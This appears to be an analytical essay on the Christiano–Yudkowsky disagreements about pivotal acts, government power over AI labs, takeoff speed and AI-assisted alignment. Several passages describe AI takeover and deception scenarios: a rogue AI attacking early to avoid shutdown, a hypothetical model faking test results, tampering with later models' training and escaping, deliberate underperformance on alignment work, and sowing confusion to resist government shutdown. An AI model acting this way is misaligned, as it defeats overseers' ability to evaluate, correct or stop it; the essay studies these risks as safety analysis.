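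In disagreement 11, Christiano says that people mostly don't know how hard the problem is. He thinks society has put very little total effort into it, so MIRI's failure to solve it isn't much evidence that nobody can. For someone unsure of the difficulty, most of the benefit comes from the easier possibilities. If the 90% and 5% rows get equal weight, stopping five projects lowers the overall risk from about 63% to 47.5%, and about two thirds of that reduction comes from the 5% row. In disagreement 21, he makes the same point without numbers: "you can get a lot of survival probability from easier worlds".

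In agreement 17, Christiano warns against assuming one specific, unlikely way for alignment to be easy and planning around it, since people would probably pick the wrong way. If things look hopeless, he suggests trying to improve the *log odds* of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their logarithm rises by the same amount each time the odds double, however low they were to begin with. By this measure, stopping five projects in the top row is a huge improvement, because it raises the chance of survival from one in a million to one in ten, even though it removes only about ten percentage points of risk.

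Both ways of counting are reasonable, but for different decisions. Someone choosing a single intervention, and expecting no others, should count in percentage points. Log odds make more sense for someone who expects many other people to be working on the problem, because raising the chance of success from one in a million to one in ten makes their later contributions worth much more.

The projects, like the six actors in the earlier calculation, may not be independent. If all six use the same flawed method, stopping five achieves nothing, whereas better alignment research, Christiano's first measure, could fix the method for everyone. The more alike the projects are, the more valuable this research is compared with any way of stopping rivals.

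### How long the risk lasts

The example ends after six projects, but more would follow, as Yudkowsky argues in point 4. A measure that lowers the risk in one year may therefore not be enough.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe stays at 5% a year. The total risk is then 40% over ten years and 92% over fifty. Halving the yearly risk lowers these figures to 22% and 72%. That is a large improvement, but if the yearly risk is never reduced again, catastrophe is still likely eventually. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves every year, the total never reaches 10%.

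So partial reductions can together end the acute risk period even if no single one does, provided the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. Christiano seems to have this in mind, since he writes that aligned AI can reduce "the period of risk", and doesn't just say that it makes each year safer. A fast enough decline would also meet Raemon's demand that people get out of the acute risk period, though they would do so gradually, with no clear date when the danger ended.

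It is much harder to say whether the yearly risk would keep falling. Better alignment methods, secure software and laws should accumulate. Once an aligned AI is as cheap and capable as an unaligned one, hardly anybody has a reason to run the unaligned kind. But dangerous AI also becomes cheaper to build, and a method that works on one generation may fail on the next. If capabilities improve faster than alignment does, the yearly risk could rise. With only a few years between weak AI and very strong AI (Agreement 10), there may also not be time for many halvings.

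### Whether aligned AIs could defend everyone else

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on alignment, commented that he agreed with almost everything in Christiano's reply, but he thought the debate also depended on a claim that the reply leaves out. He believes that, even with help from an equally or more capable aligned AGI, the only defence against an out-of-control AGI bent on killing everyone would be aggressive acts far outside the Overton window, such as preventing anyone from creating it. One of his reasons is the possibility of "gray goo", machines that copy themselves and consume everything around them.

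Later in 2022, Byrnes argued in the post *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that defence may fail even when well-aligned AIs exist. If he is right, using up free energy isn't enough, and one careless project could still kill everyone after all the careful ones had succeeded.

For example, if a rogue AI released an engineered disease, an aligned AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make it and billions of people would have to agree to take it, while the rogue AI wouldn't need anybody's agreement. An aligned AI also has to stay within what its owners and the law allow. It might conclude that the only reliable protection is to take control of other people's computers, but a company that wants an obedient and law-abiding AI will have trained it not to do that.

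*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* states that a pre-emptive strike is necessary only if nobody can realistically defend against the attacker. If people could use nanotechnology to build defences that reliably beat a nanotechnology attack, the usual example would no longer support a pivotal act. If defence is easier than attack, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first.

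But defenders have to be good enough in every field, because an attacker needs only one gap. If nanotechnology turned out to favour defenders, an unaligned superintelligence would choose some other means of attack. If there were ten means of attack and defenders had an independent 90% chance of closing off each, they would close off all ten only about 35% of the time. This is a serious difficulty for Christiano, because free energy is useful to a rogue AI even if very little of it is left in most places.

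*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a different failure, in which developers solve alignment, in the sense that AGIs follow orders, but nobody performs a pivotal act. AGIs then spread to more and more people and soon become able to improve themselves. The result is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, in which each does best by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. The first to attack probably wins, by hiding while its AGI rapidly improves its own intelligence and weapons. Cruel people may order an attack while better people hope for peace, and the outcome could be extinction or a permanent dystopia. A later edit adds that the first groups to control AGIs will probably foresee this and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

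Better alignment research wouldn't help here, and might make things worse by giving every would-be attacker a reliable weapon. In the six-project example, *p* would have to include the chance that somebody orders a perfectly aligned AGI to do something terrible.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the first to attack probably wins. If other AGIs could find a hidden AGI early and combine against it, attacking would no longer be the best choice whatever the others did, so the situation wouldn't be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Governments already watch for secret weapons programmes, with mixed success. Nobody has shown whether they could detect one run by an AGI.

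The first attacks might also fail, because an AI might attack before it is certain to win. Yudkowsky's rogue AI waits for certainty, but *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists several reasons why one might not. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down or delete it may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It may want, and try to get, something less ambitious than control of the world. It may also be overconfident. The post cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model whose developers will replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance.

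If so, people could face misaligned AIs that are weaker than them, or about as strong, before they face one they can't resist. They would learn from the failed attempts, and a real attempt would probably persuade more legislators than any experiment. This helps Christiano's case more than Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't show that the last and most capable attacker would also fail. Even a conflict in which people and a rogue AI were closely matched could kill a great many people.

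Byrnes seems right that this is one of the main things the two sides disagree about. But even if defence can't work, as he argues, governments could still prevent a dangerous AGI from being built by enforcing a halt. His argument therefore weakens the case for Christiano's third measure much more than the case for his second, because demonstrating the danger might lead to such a halt.

### Who agreed with Christiano

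Several well-known alignment researchers endorsed the reply in its comments. Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed with almost all of it, meaning that he would have agreed with the claims without knowing who had made them. He also listed exceptions, and in response to one, Christiano retracted a claim that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete while still being worse than people in many important ways. Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky the year before, gave "strong +1s" to many of the points. Alex Turner had privately written his own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky and was happy to find that much of it matched Christiano's.

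Kulveit also broadly agreed. In a 2024 review, he said that where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree, most people working on the problem had been closer to Christiano in 2022 and mostly still were. He thought Christiano's reply showed that stating one's beliefs can be useful even without much justification.

The endorsements are reasonable evidence about what researchers believed, but they aren't much evidence about disagreement 5. A person can agree with almost all of 46 items and still doubt that one, as Byrnes's comment shows. Shah also belonged to DeepMind's alignment team and may have been one of the eight people in its survey, in which case the endorsements and the survey overlap.

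Vanessa Kosoy, in her review, traced most of the disagreements to three sources: how fast takeoff will be, how promising it is to align AI of roughly the kind companies already build, and what sort of argument people should accept. The first two matter most for partial reductions, because people get many chances to lower the risk if takeoff is slow and methods keep working as AI improves, but may get only one if takeoff is fast and methods stop working.

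Yudkowsky asked Turner in the comments why he had kept his list private. He worried that people were afraid to disagree with him because of how others would react, and said that anyone who thought they had a solution should speak up. Some readers replied that he was a large part of the reason they didn't. One wrote that people stop proposing plans when a respected figure keeps telling them their attempts are useless. Such discouragement is another reason to doubt how much the failed search for a pivotal weak act proves.

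He doesn't seem to have answered disagreement 5 or 6 in writing, there or later. Disagreement 6 is about the overwhelming power that a pivotal act would give to whoever performed it. His comment on Critch's essay, posted around the same time, is perhaps the nearest thing to an answer, because his question about countries that refuse applies here too. None of Christiano's three measures covers a project that has seen the evidence, ignored the research and decided to carry on.

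## Overwhelming power and how governments would respond to it

A government could send the police to stop an AGI project, but a laboratory would have to rely on whatever its own AGI could do, and some of the projects it had to stop would be in countries with nuclear weapons. In disagreement 6, Christiano argues that a laboratory able to stop them all would have far more power than the task suggests, and that governments would fight hard to keep it from gaining that power.

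The power he means is a *decisive strategic advantage*, or enough power over all rivals to impose one's will on the world. His post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* calls it "overwhelming hard power". Hard power is the ability to force people to do things rather than persuade them. An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it, and a pivotal act is one possible use of it. Two governments that ended the danger by treaty would not need such an advantage.

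### Christiano's argument step by step

1. Many of the pivotal acts Yudkowsky discusses require a laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which it then uses for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers.
2. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order.
3. Existing states would see this as a threat to their existence, and they would be right.
4. Yudkowsky seems to think this is the most realistic way to get the policy, although he also thinks that building the necessary AI would very probably destroy the world. Preferring it to ordinary political influence takes extreme confidence about the details of politics.
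5. Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, how strongly and effectively governments would respond, and how toxic such a plan is.

The second step holds only if a machine built to burn GPUs would give its owner other powers too. Yudkowsky can't easily deny that it would, because he argues in point 8 of the list that abilities generalize, so nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. By the same reasoning, a system that could get into every military base and destroy the GPUs could probably destroy the radar as well. The laboratory might train its AI to refuse all other orders, but foreign governments would have to take the laboratory's word for that.

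The laboratory would also have to keep its power for years, since people would go on trying to build new chips and new AIs. One commenter concluded that any real pivotal act would require the AI team to become a world government. Another, who thought such acts might be necessary, wanted them to leave the political system alone except where AI safety was at stake, because the temptation to remake the world to suit one's own ideology would be extreme. That is a sensible rule for the laboratory to follow, but another country's military would have no way to enforce it.

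In his first step, Christiano claims only that "many" pivotal acts need this much power. The easier act that Yudkowsky won't name might need less, but it presumably still needs a great deal if burning all GPUs is only a mild overestimate of the power required.

### Politics compared with a pivotal act

Christiano admits that restricting computers by political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky estimates survival to be.

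Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments agree to an effective restriction, and a 20% chance that people then use the extra time well enough to survive. This route alone gives humanity a 1% chance of survival. Anyone who puts the total chance far below 1% has to reject at least one of these two figures. Now suppose a laboratory that attempts a pivotal act has a 1% chance of aligning its AGI in time, and a 50% chance of then succeeding before a government stops it. This gives a 0.5% chance, half that of the restriction route.

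The figures are invented, but they show why pessimism about alignment doesn't automatically favour a pivotal act. A laboratory with a lead of a few months has to align a very powerful system almost at once, whereas governments that managed to restrict computing might give researchers decades. The political route therefore becomes more attractive as the short-run prospects for alignment look worse, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

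Yudkowsky could reply that the chance of an effective restriction is far below 5%. Christiano says that extreme confidence about the policy situation might be justified in someone who knew much more about government than he does, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to be one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if Christiano doesn't know much about government either, he can't be very sure that governments would respond effectively to an attempted takeover.

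The two sides had argued about the burden of proof before. Christiano complained that people at MIRI seemed to expect a strong world government to come from an AI laboratory taking over the world, rather than from gradual political change or conflict between states. He said nobody had argued for this or acknowledged how surprising it was. Someone replied that they found Christiano's claims in this area just as surprising, and that he hadn't acknowledged this either. Neither side had offered much evidence about how governments behave.

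Yudkowsky's later conduct has narrowed the dispute. Whatever he preferred in 2022, he now spends his effort on traditional policy influence, the route Christiano thought more promising, though the policy he wants is unusual. In March 2023 he publicly called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs, and he has kept asking governments for a halt since.

### What Yudkowsky had already conceded

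Yudkowsky had already agreed with part of Christiano's disagreement 6. He expects every known pivotal act to stay outside the Overton window and doesn't advocate burning GPUs, so the two don't disagree if Christiano meant only that people would hate the idea.

But Christiano is also talking about what armies and intelligence agencies would do to prevent a pivotal act, and the list has very little about them. When Yudkowsky explains why nobody can simply stop the other AGI projects, the opponents he mentions are other actors "on roughly the same level as you", by which he seems to mean other developers. A state has more power than a laboratory inside its borders and could, for example, cut off its electricity.

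Yudkowsky's best answer is that governments could not stop a laboratory whose AGI was powerful enough. If a misaligned AI could use microscopic machines to kill everybody within the same second, as he imagines in the list, an equally capable aligned one could burn the GPUs before any government reacted. Christiano agrees that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running in a server farm somewhere, people would have very little chance of keeping control of their future. He can't consistently say that states would be helpless against such an AI but could easily defeat a laboratory that had an equally powerful aligned one.

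He can say that states would act earlier, while the project still consisted of buildings, chips and employees. He also expects other AIs of nearly the same ability to exist by then, and governments to have some of them. The dispute about governments is therefore partly about how much warning they would get. If a laboratory's AI became overwhelmingly powerful over a weekend, the law would hardly matter. If it took two years, the laboratory would have to hide its progress from its staff, investors and suppliers, from rival spies and from its own government.

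Christiano's confidence in governments seems at odds with his pessimism about how the world would respond to AI risk, which COVID-19 had deepened. Replying to another commenter who had listed reasons why the pandemic was an easier challenge than AI, Kulveit suggested that COVID-19 hurt people and businesses but didn't exactly threaten states, some of which even became more powerful, whereas AI might clearly threaten the states themselves. This difference helps reconcile Christiano's views, because governments have had far more practice at defending their own power than at handling strange new technical risks. They could easily fail to prevent misaligned AI and still crush a company that tried to rule them.

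If so, a laboratory attempting a pivotal act might meet fiercer resistance than a careless one that was about to kill everyone by accident.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most developed account of how rival states would behave. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

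The reasoning supports Christiano's third step. A state with a superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and can dominate them if it doesn't. Its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in both cases, so promising them that the AI is perfectly aligned would not help. It might make things worse, because an obedient superintelligence is a more useful weapon.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of AI deterrence and restate its central claim, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. This prediction is based on what states would have reason to do, and nobody has yet bombed a data centre to stop a superintelligence. It could be wrong, because a state might not notice the project in time, might not know which data centre mattered, or might decide that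 war with a nuclear power was worse than the risk of letting the project continue. States have tolerated rivals' weapons programmes before, including some that frightened them.

The threat of sabotage would also force a well-meaning laboratory to hurry and to work in secret, where outside experts couldn't check its alignment methods. Critch was thinking of both laboratories and militaries when he called a process shared among many institutions safer than one laboratory's plan to act alone.

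But if the threat of sabotage worked reliably, it would also stop dangerous AGI projects without using an AGI. This would count against point 6, because states would be using spies, hackers and missiles to do what Yudkowsky thinks requires a pivotal act. However, while a threat against a large data centre deters a government that owns one, it does little about an unknown group that needs only a small amount of computing power. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors.

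### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

A company's own government can act against it more easily than a foreign government can. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

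According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department was able to act so fast most likely because it relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

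The government feared that attackers could get past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to do it. He said the result amounted to a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day.

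The controls lasted eighteen days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then lifted the restrictions. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that ten days before the letter, an executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted that the government still hadn't published its framework for frontier models.

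This is good evidence that a government will act quickly and forcefully against a leading AI company. One letter, with no new law, was enough to make a company worth nearly a trillion dollars withdraw its best products over a disputed flaw in their safeguards. A government would presumably do more about a company that was preparing to overpower it. A laboratory planning a covert takeover would also have to hide it from its major investors and suppliers. Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, is said to have been the partner that reported the flaw.

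The order is weaker evidence that governments would respond *effectively*. If Anthropic's account is right, officials misjudged the danger. They reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and they were already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The order also left Anthropic with access to its models, which is what a laboratory would need for a pivotal act such as burning the world's GPUs. The models were still on its servers, the order's terms didn't stop its American employees from running them, and such an act wouldn't require customers.

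Neither the withdrawal nor the theory of sabotage tests a real attempt at a pivotal act. Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting what states would do. Anthropic was selling a product it had publicly announced, and it obeyed the letter because it is a law-abiding company with a great deal to lose. Nobody has seen how a government would deal with a laboratory that had a decisive strategic advantage, or was weeks away from one, and ignored such a letter.

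The case is evidence that ordinary means can stop an AI developer, at least when the developer and the government are in the same country. The Commerce Department has no such power over Zhipu, and it couldn't recall GLM-5.3 from the people who have already downloaded it.

### Whether a pivotal act could still be necessary

Most of disagreement 6 is about the drawbacks of a pivotal act and its chance of success. That doesn't refute point 6, because a pivotal act could be dangerous, illegal and likely to fail and still be necessary for humanity's survival. If Christiano is right that governments would stop any laboratory that tried, and Yudkowsky is right that nothing else would work, then humanity needs a pivotal act but can't carry one out. That conclusion is logically consistent with the pessimism of "AGI Ruin".

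Only the fourth step challenges the claim that a pivotal act is required, because there Christiano says ordinary politics has a better chance. If politics can restrict dangerous computing well enough and for long enough, nobody has to use an AGI to do it. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and the events of June 2026 support it only a little. They show that one government can restrain a company it already controls, but not that several governments can restrain one another.

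Yudkowsky also doesn't specify in point 6 who has to perform the act. He writes about "actors with AGI", while Christiano objects mainly to a laboratory doing it. A government could take over the leading project and perform the act itself, and the laboratory would then no longer have to fear its own state. But other states would be more alarmed, because the overwhelming power would belong to a rival government. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to attack the project before it gains that power. Bringing those states into the project would remove much of their reason to attack. But if all the major powers could agree on that, they could probably also agree to enforce a halt, and they wouldn't need an AGI to overpower anyone.

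## How useful AI becomes before it is dangerous

An AI that helps researchers write better alignment papers doesn't have to overpower anyone. Whether such help could replace a pivotal act depends on whether AI becomes very useful for safety work well before it can defeat humanity, or only at about the same time. This factual question underlies both of Yudkowsky's claims. If the help comes well before the danger, people get a period in which they can survive their mistakes and learn from them. Otherwise they get no such period, because any AI capable enough to be worth using could also kill them.

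In disagreement 7 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that Yudkowsky is probably wrong about the order in which AI will gain abilities. He expects AI to make small contributions, such as suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time AI can double that pace, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

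He agrees that AI help doesn't make the alignment problem go away, because if people can't solve it, it isn't obvious why AIs would. But he rejects the argument that self-improving AI quickly becomes lethal, since the same AI would be "accelerating the timetable for both alignment and capabilities".

Speeding up alignment research and capabilities research equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that at human speed, solving alignment would take twelve years and building a fatal AI would take eight. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the fatal AI arrives in about ten months and the solution in about fourteen. To reverse the order, alignment research would have to speed up more than one and a half times as much as capabilities research. Legislators and treaty negotiators, still working at their old pace, would have about ten months to respond instead of eight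 years.

Disagreement 7 is therefore a good answer to one argument for doom, but it gives a reason for hope only if AI speeds up safety work more than everything else. That could happen because AI is better suited to safety work, or because people deliberately use more of it for safety. The cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean propose is a way to force companies to shift their use of AI toward safety.

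### Whether useful skills come without dangerous ones

Yudkowsky argues in point 8 that the best algorithms for solving the problems people want solved also solve problems they would rather leave unsolved, just as an algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. This implies that AI can't be much better suited to safety work than to dangerous work. An AI that understood other AIs well enough to align them would presumably also know how to make them more powerful and how to get around its makers' precautions.

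lc thinks this "just turned out to be wrong", at least in the way that matters. Companies spend billions of dollars on training environments, which are sets of practice tasks in a particular field with a way of scoring the results. When they spend more on one skill, it improves much faster than the others. Some of the improvement carries over, but lc doesn't think it carries over "readily", as Yudkowsky claimed. Companies could train models in the same way to notice when another model has cheated on a task, or to check whether its account of what it did is accurate. lc admits that they may not have the right incentives to do enough of this.

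Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was confused that lc chose software development as an example of a skill that companies train, because Yudkowsky would rather AI were bad at it. Habryka says companies train models on whatever is profitable and easy to score, so the models are much better at programming and AI research than at work that would help mainly with safety. He also thinks lc misread point 8. Yudkowsky claims that an AI able to do really important work will have the unwanted skills too, though he obviously knows that a chess program can only play chess.

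Habryka and lc then argued about how much training in one field helps in others. Habryka thinks companies can push a single skill slightly ahead of the rest, but have to improve the whole model to improve that skill a lot. lc asked why companies don't then just train models on mathematics, where problems are easy to produce, and wait for them to become good lawyers. Habryka's best guess was that a model trained so narrowly would stop improving even at mathematics, because it would adapt too closely to its practice problems.

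Another commenter leaned towards lc's view because the training behind OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 seemed to help surprisingly little in other areas. But the commenter added that software is unusually easy to train for, because there are plenty of examples online and a computer can partly check the results. Neither is true of the alignment research Habryka has in mind.

If lc's objection to point 8 is right and skills carry over poorly, an AI can be very good at profitable work without being dangerously capable at everything, but it also won't pick up the skills for alignment research from that work. Somebody would have to train it for alignment research specifically, and nobody knows how to score a new idea about aligning a superintelligence.

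In disagreement 15, Christiano replies to point 11, where Yudkowsky doubts that people could train an AI on safe tasks and then trust it with something like nanotechnology. Christiano says this ignores the kind of system developers are likely to build. He expects early transformative AI to learn small tasks with quick feedback, and then to combine these skills in large collaborative projects. Many people would work on the projects at first, and AI would gradually take over more of the work. Large engineering firms already work like this. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner even though none of its employees could design the whole thing alone.

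lc considers this a very good prediction for 2022, when the best-known language model was GPT-3. Besides matching how companies now train their models, it anticipates the practice of measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete.

Kosoy is sceptical of a related idea, that developers could stay safe by splitting an AI's work into pieces small enough for people to check one at a time. This works for a formal proof, where each line either follows or doesn't. She thinks most reasoning can't be checked this way, because it involves doing experiments and relying on an understanding built up along the way, which nobody can get from one small piece. Her objection is stronger against splitting up the checking than against splitting up the work, since scientists and engineers divide work all the time.

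Disagreement 25 is about manipulation. Yudkowsky expects any AI able to perform a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people, so having two AIs debate in front of a human judge would be pointless. Christiano answers that an AI with a humanlike mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, and either could come first. He gives several reasons to expect research to come first. Developers would train the AI mainly for research, give it tools designed for research and have many copies work together on it, whereas an AI trying to win a debate would often work alone. He also suspects, very weakly, that AI has a greater natural advantage at research than at persuasion, because research is so far from anything people evolved to do.

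These reasons are sensible, and they would make an AI that does research safer to talk to, but they do less to make the AI itself safe. An AI that is bad at persuasion could still find flaws in the software that confines it, or design a more powerful successor.

An AI might not need much persuasive skill to undermine human control. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a lecture in which Christiano said that an AI attempting this could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was to blame or the government was abusing its power. Disagreement 25 is about the order in which abilities arrive, so this doesn't contradict it. But people with ordinary abilities recruit allies and spread confusion, so an AI could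 do both long before it was superhuman at either.

### Whether the danger comes suddenly

Yudkowsky's point 15 is that fast capability gains seem likely, and may simultaneously break many of the things alignment depends on. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a very long time what people wanted served that end fairly well. Then, in an extremely short time by evolutionary standards, people developed technology far beyond anything their ancestors had known, including contraception. They also began to reflect on themselves more and learn more from their culture. Many of the connections between what people wanted and how many children they had broke at around the same time.

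An AI might behave well at every stage of its development and then fail in many ways after one sharp improvement in capability. If so, the help that Christiano expects from earlier systems could be of very little use, because the methods they helped develop would stop working just when people needed them.

Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI involves a leap from low intelligence to high. Developers keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so they can keep correcting it. He also thinks natural selection is a weak comparison because nobody was steering it, and prefers animal breeding. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits, at least across the range of behaviour people show now. Kosoy answers that people might learn to game whatever test the breeders used.

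Takeoff speed is the first of the three sources to which she traces the whole dispute, and she suggests a way in which smooth progress could still take everyone by surprise. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress with a curve whose growth rate is proportional to the square of its current level. If *x* is the level of AI and *k* a constant, then

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², which gives *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)).

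This curve has no jumps, but it grows without limit as time *t* approaches *T*. The time remaining until *T* at any moment is 1/(*kx*).

Kosoy proposes using two such curves and taking whichever is higher. One represents AI that helps with research in mundane ways, such as writing tools, and the other represents AI whose design is well suited to improving itself. The second starts lower and eventually overtakes the first. When it does, the growth rate can jump but the level of AI doesn't, so someone tracking only the level would notice nothing unusual that day. If *k* is ten times as large for the second curve, and the first had ten years left before it shot up, the second has one year left.

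Her model shows only that this is possible. She says her theoretical work supports the idea that AI could become very good at self-improvement before it is comparably good at other things, whereas Christiano sees nothing special about that skill. A commenter on her review gave a simpler argument for a similar view. The commenter argued that progress would be gradual until AI can do research on its own, because hardware and investment grow slowly, and would then reach superintelligence within months, because AIs think so much faster than people. On this view, we can learn very little from years of gradual progress about what comes afterwards.

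The danger could also rise suddenly even if ability rises gradually. One of lc's commenters compared the risk from AI to a ReLU, a function that is zero for negative inputs and climbs steadily for positive ones. If AI is now at −50 and moves up by one unit a month, the risk stays at zero for fifty months, while the safety techniques seem to be working. In the commenter's story, a model called GPT-6 seems all right. GPT-6.2, only slightly more capable, fakes its test results until its makers start using it, then tampers with the training of later models and escapes.

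lc argues that developers can keep up even if the techniques that worked on GPT-3 don't work on GPT-5.4, because they only have to manage one step at a time, such as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A good objection is that a step can be small in ability and still be the first at which deceiving the developers would succeed. lc would probably agree, since he says the outcome depends on how powerful a system people can build before current methods fail. He doesn't know where that point is, and complains that nothing in the list helps anyone find it.

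Informed people still disagree about how sudden the change will be. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

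*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) describes a November debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. They agreed that the difference isn't huge and that society needs a plan either way.

### Whether current methods will keep working

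Even if takeoff is slow, AI can help with alignment only if it is reasonably well aligned itself. Kosoy's second source of disagreement with Christiano is that he is fairly hopeful about aligning AI of roughly the kind companies already build, and she isn't.

One of her reasons is that nobody understands how these systems apply what they learn in training to new situations. Another is that training might produce an agent with a goal its designers never specified. She thinks this becomes more likely the more developers rely on brute force rather than designs they understand.

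She also thinks the safer methods tend to be less competitive. A model that only imitates human writing has to reproduce people's spelling and phrasing as carefully as their facts, which is a very inefficient way to learn to answer questions. Developers therefore also train it directly for good results. This makes the model more useful, but it no longer only imitates people, so they lose whatever safety the imitation provided.

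An AI might also be able to help but choose not to. Christiano thinks training makes this unlikely, because developers constantly reward impressive work and so weed out any AI that hides what it can do. Kosoy says it depends on where they train it. An AI trained in a field with plenty of data could fail on purpose in a field with very little, such as alignment research, because no one would have trained it not to.

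Kosoy calls the more hopeful, experimental side "Prosers" and the more pessimistic, theoretical side "Poets", and puts herself and Yudkowsky among the Poets. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he doesn't believe in solving alignment on paper either. He thinks guessing the solution is "still impossibly hard" even with some safe attempts on weaker systems. His advice to humanity is "back off and augment", by which he means stopping AI development and making people more intelligent first. He therefore agrees with Christiano that today's researchers need help, but he wants more intelligent people to provide it, where Christiano would use AI.

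### Who has predicted better

The third source of disagreement is what sort of argument should persuade anyone. Christiano repeatedly accuses Yudkowsky of overconfidence, and Kosoy partly sympathizes with Christiano. She calls Yudkowsky's bet that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson an incredibly biased prediction. But she thinks one of Yudkowsky's arguments survives the criticism. He argues that an important oversight in a rocket's design is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it unexpectedly fuel-efficient. On this argument, uncertainty about AI is a reason to worry, even for someone who can't say which problem will be fatal.

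lc set out in April 2026 to see how both men's arguments had aged, and concluded that the four years since had been "kinder to Paul's predictions than to Eliezer's". He isn't an alignment researcher, and he still agrees with most of the list. But he came to think that phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence" do most of the work in it, because Yudkowsky never says what level he means. Nothing that happens with an ordinary model can then count against him. lc credits Christiano with foreseeing how companies would train AI, that people and AI would work closely together, and that AI would become useful for economically valuable tasks before it became dangerous. He adds that the fast capability gains of point 15 haven't arrived.

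Yudkowsky often compares AI to a rocket, saying that a person can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. lc replies that other people seem to have predicted the path of AI rather well, and that they may understand AI better than Yudkowsky does.

A commenter thought lc was too generous to those other people. In the commenter's view, predicting the path "pretty precisely" is a very high bar that nobody has met, though Christiano has come closer than Yudkowsky. Christiano has made mistakes too. He apparently lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, having thought early success less likely than Yudkowsky did, and he now thinks a slow takeoff less likely than he used to. In both cases he expected AI to move more slowly than it has.

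Other critics thought lc was testing the wrong thing. One early reader of his essay expects AI to change so much before it becomes AGI that we can learn little about alignment from today's models. lc doesn't share that view. But even if today's methods lead to AGI, all the evidence he had in April 2026 came from models too weak to take over. It shows that Christiano understood how AI would develop up to that point better than Yudkowsky did, but not yet which of them is right about what happens when an AI could take over.

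### What AI had contributed by the spring of 2026

Some of lc's commenters disagreed about whether AI was already helping with alignment. One said that AI working on its own had produced stronger published results in safety than in capabilities, and gave two examples. *Claudini* used automated research to discover the best known algorithms for attacking language models, which find inputs that make a model misbehave. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* applies AI to the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The commenter attributed the stronger safety results to such experiments needing much less computing power than capabilities research, which lets an automated researcher make far more attempts for the same money.

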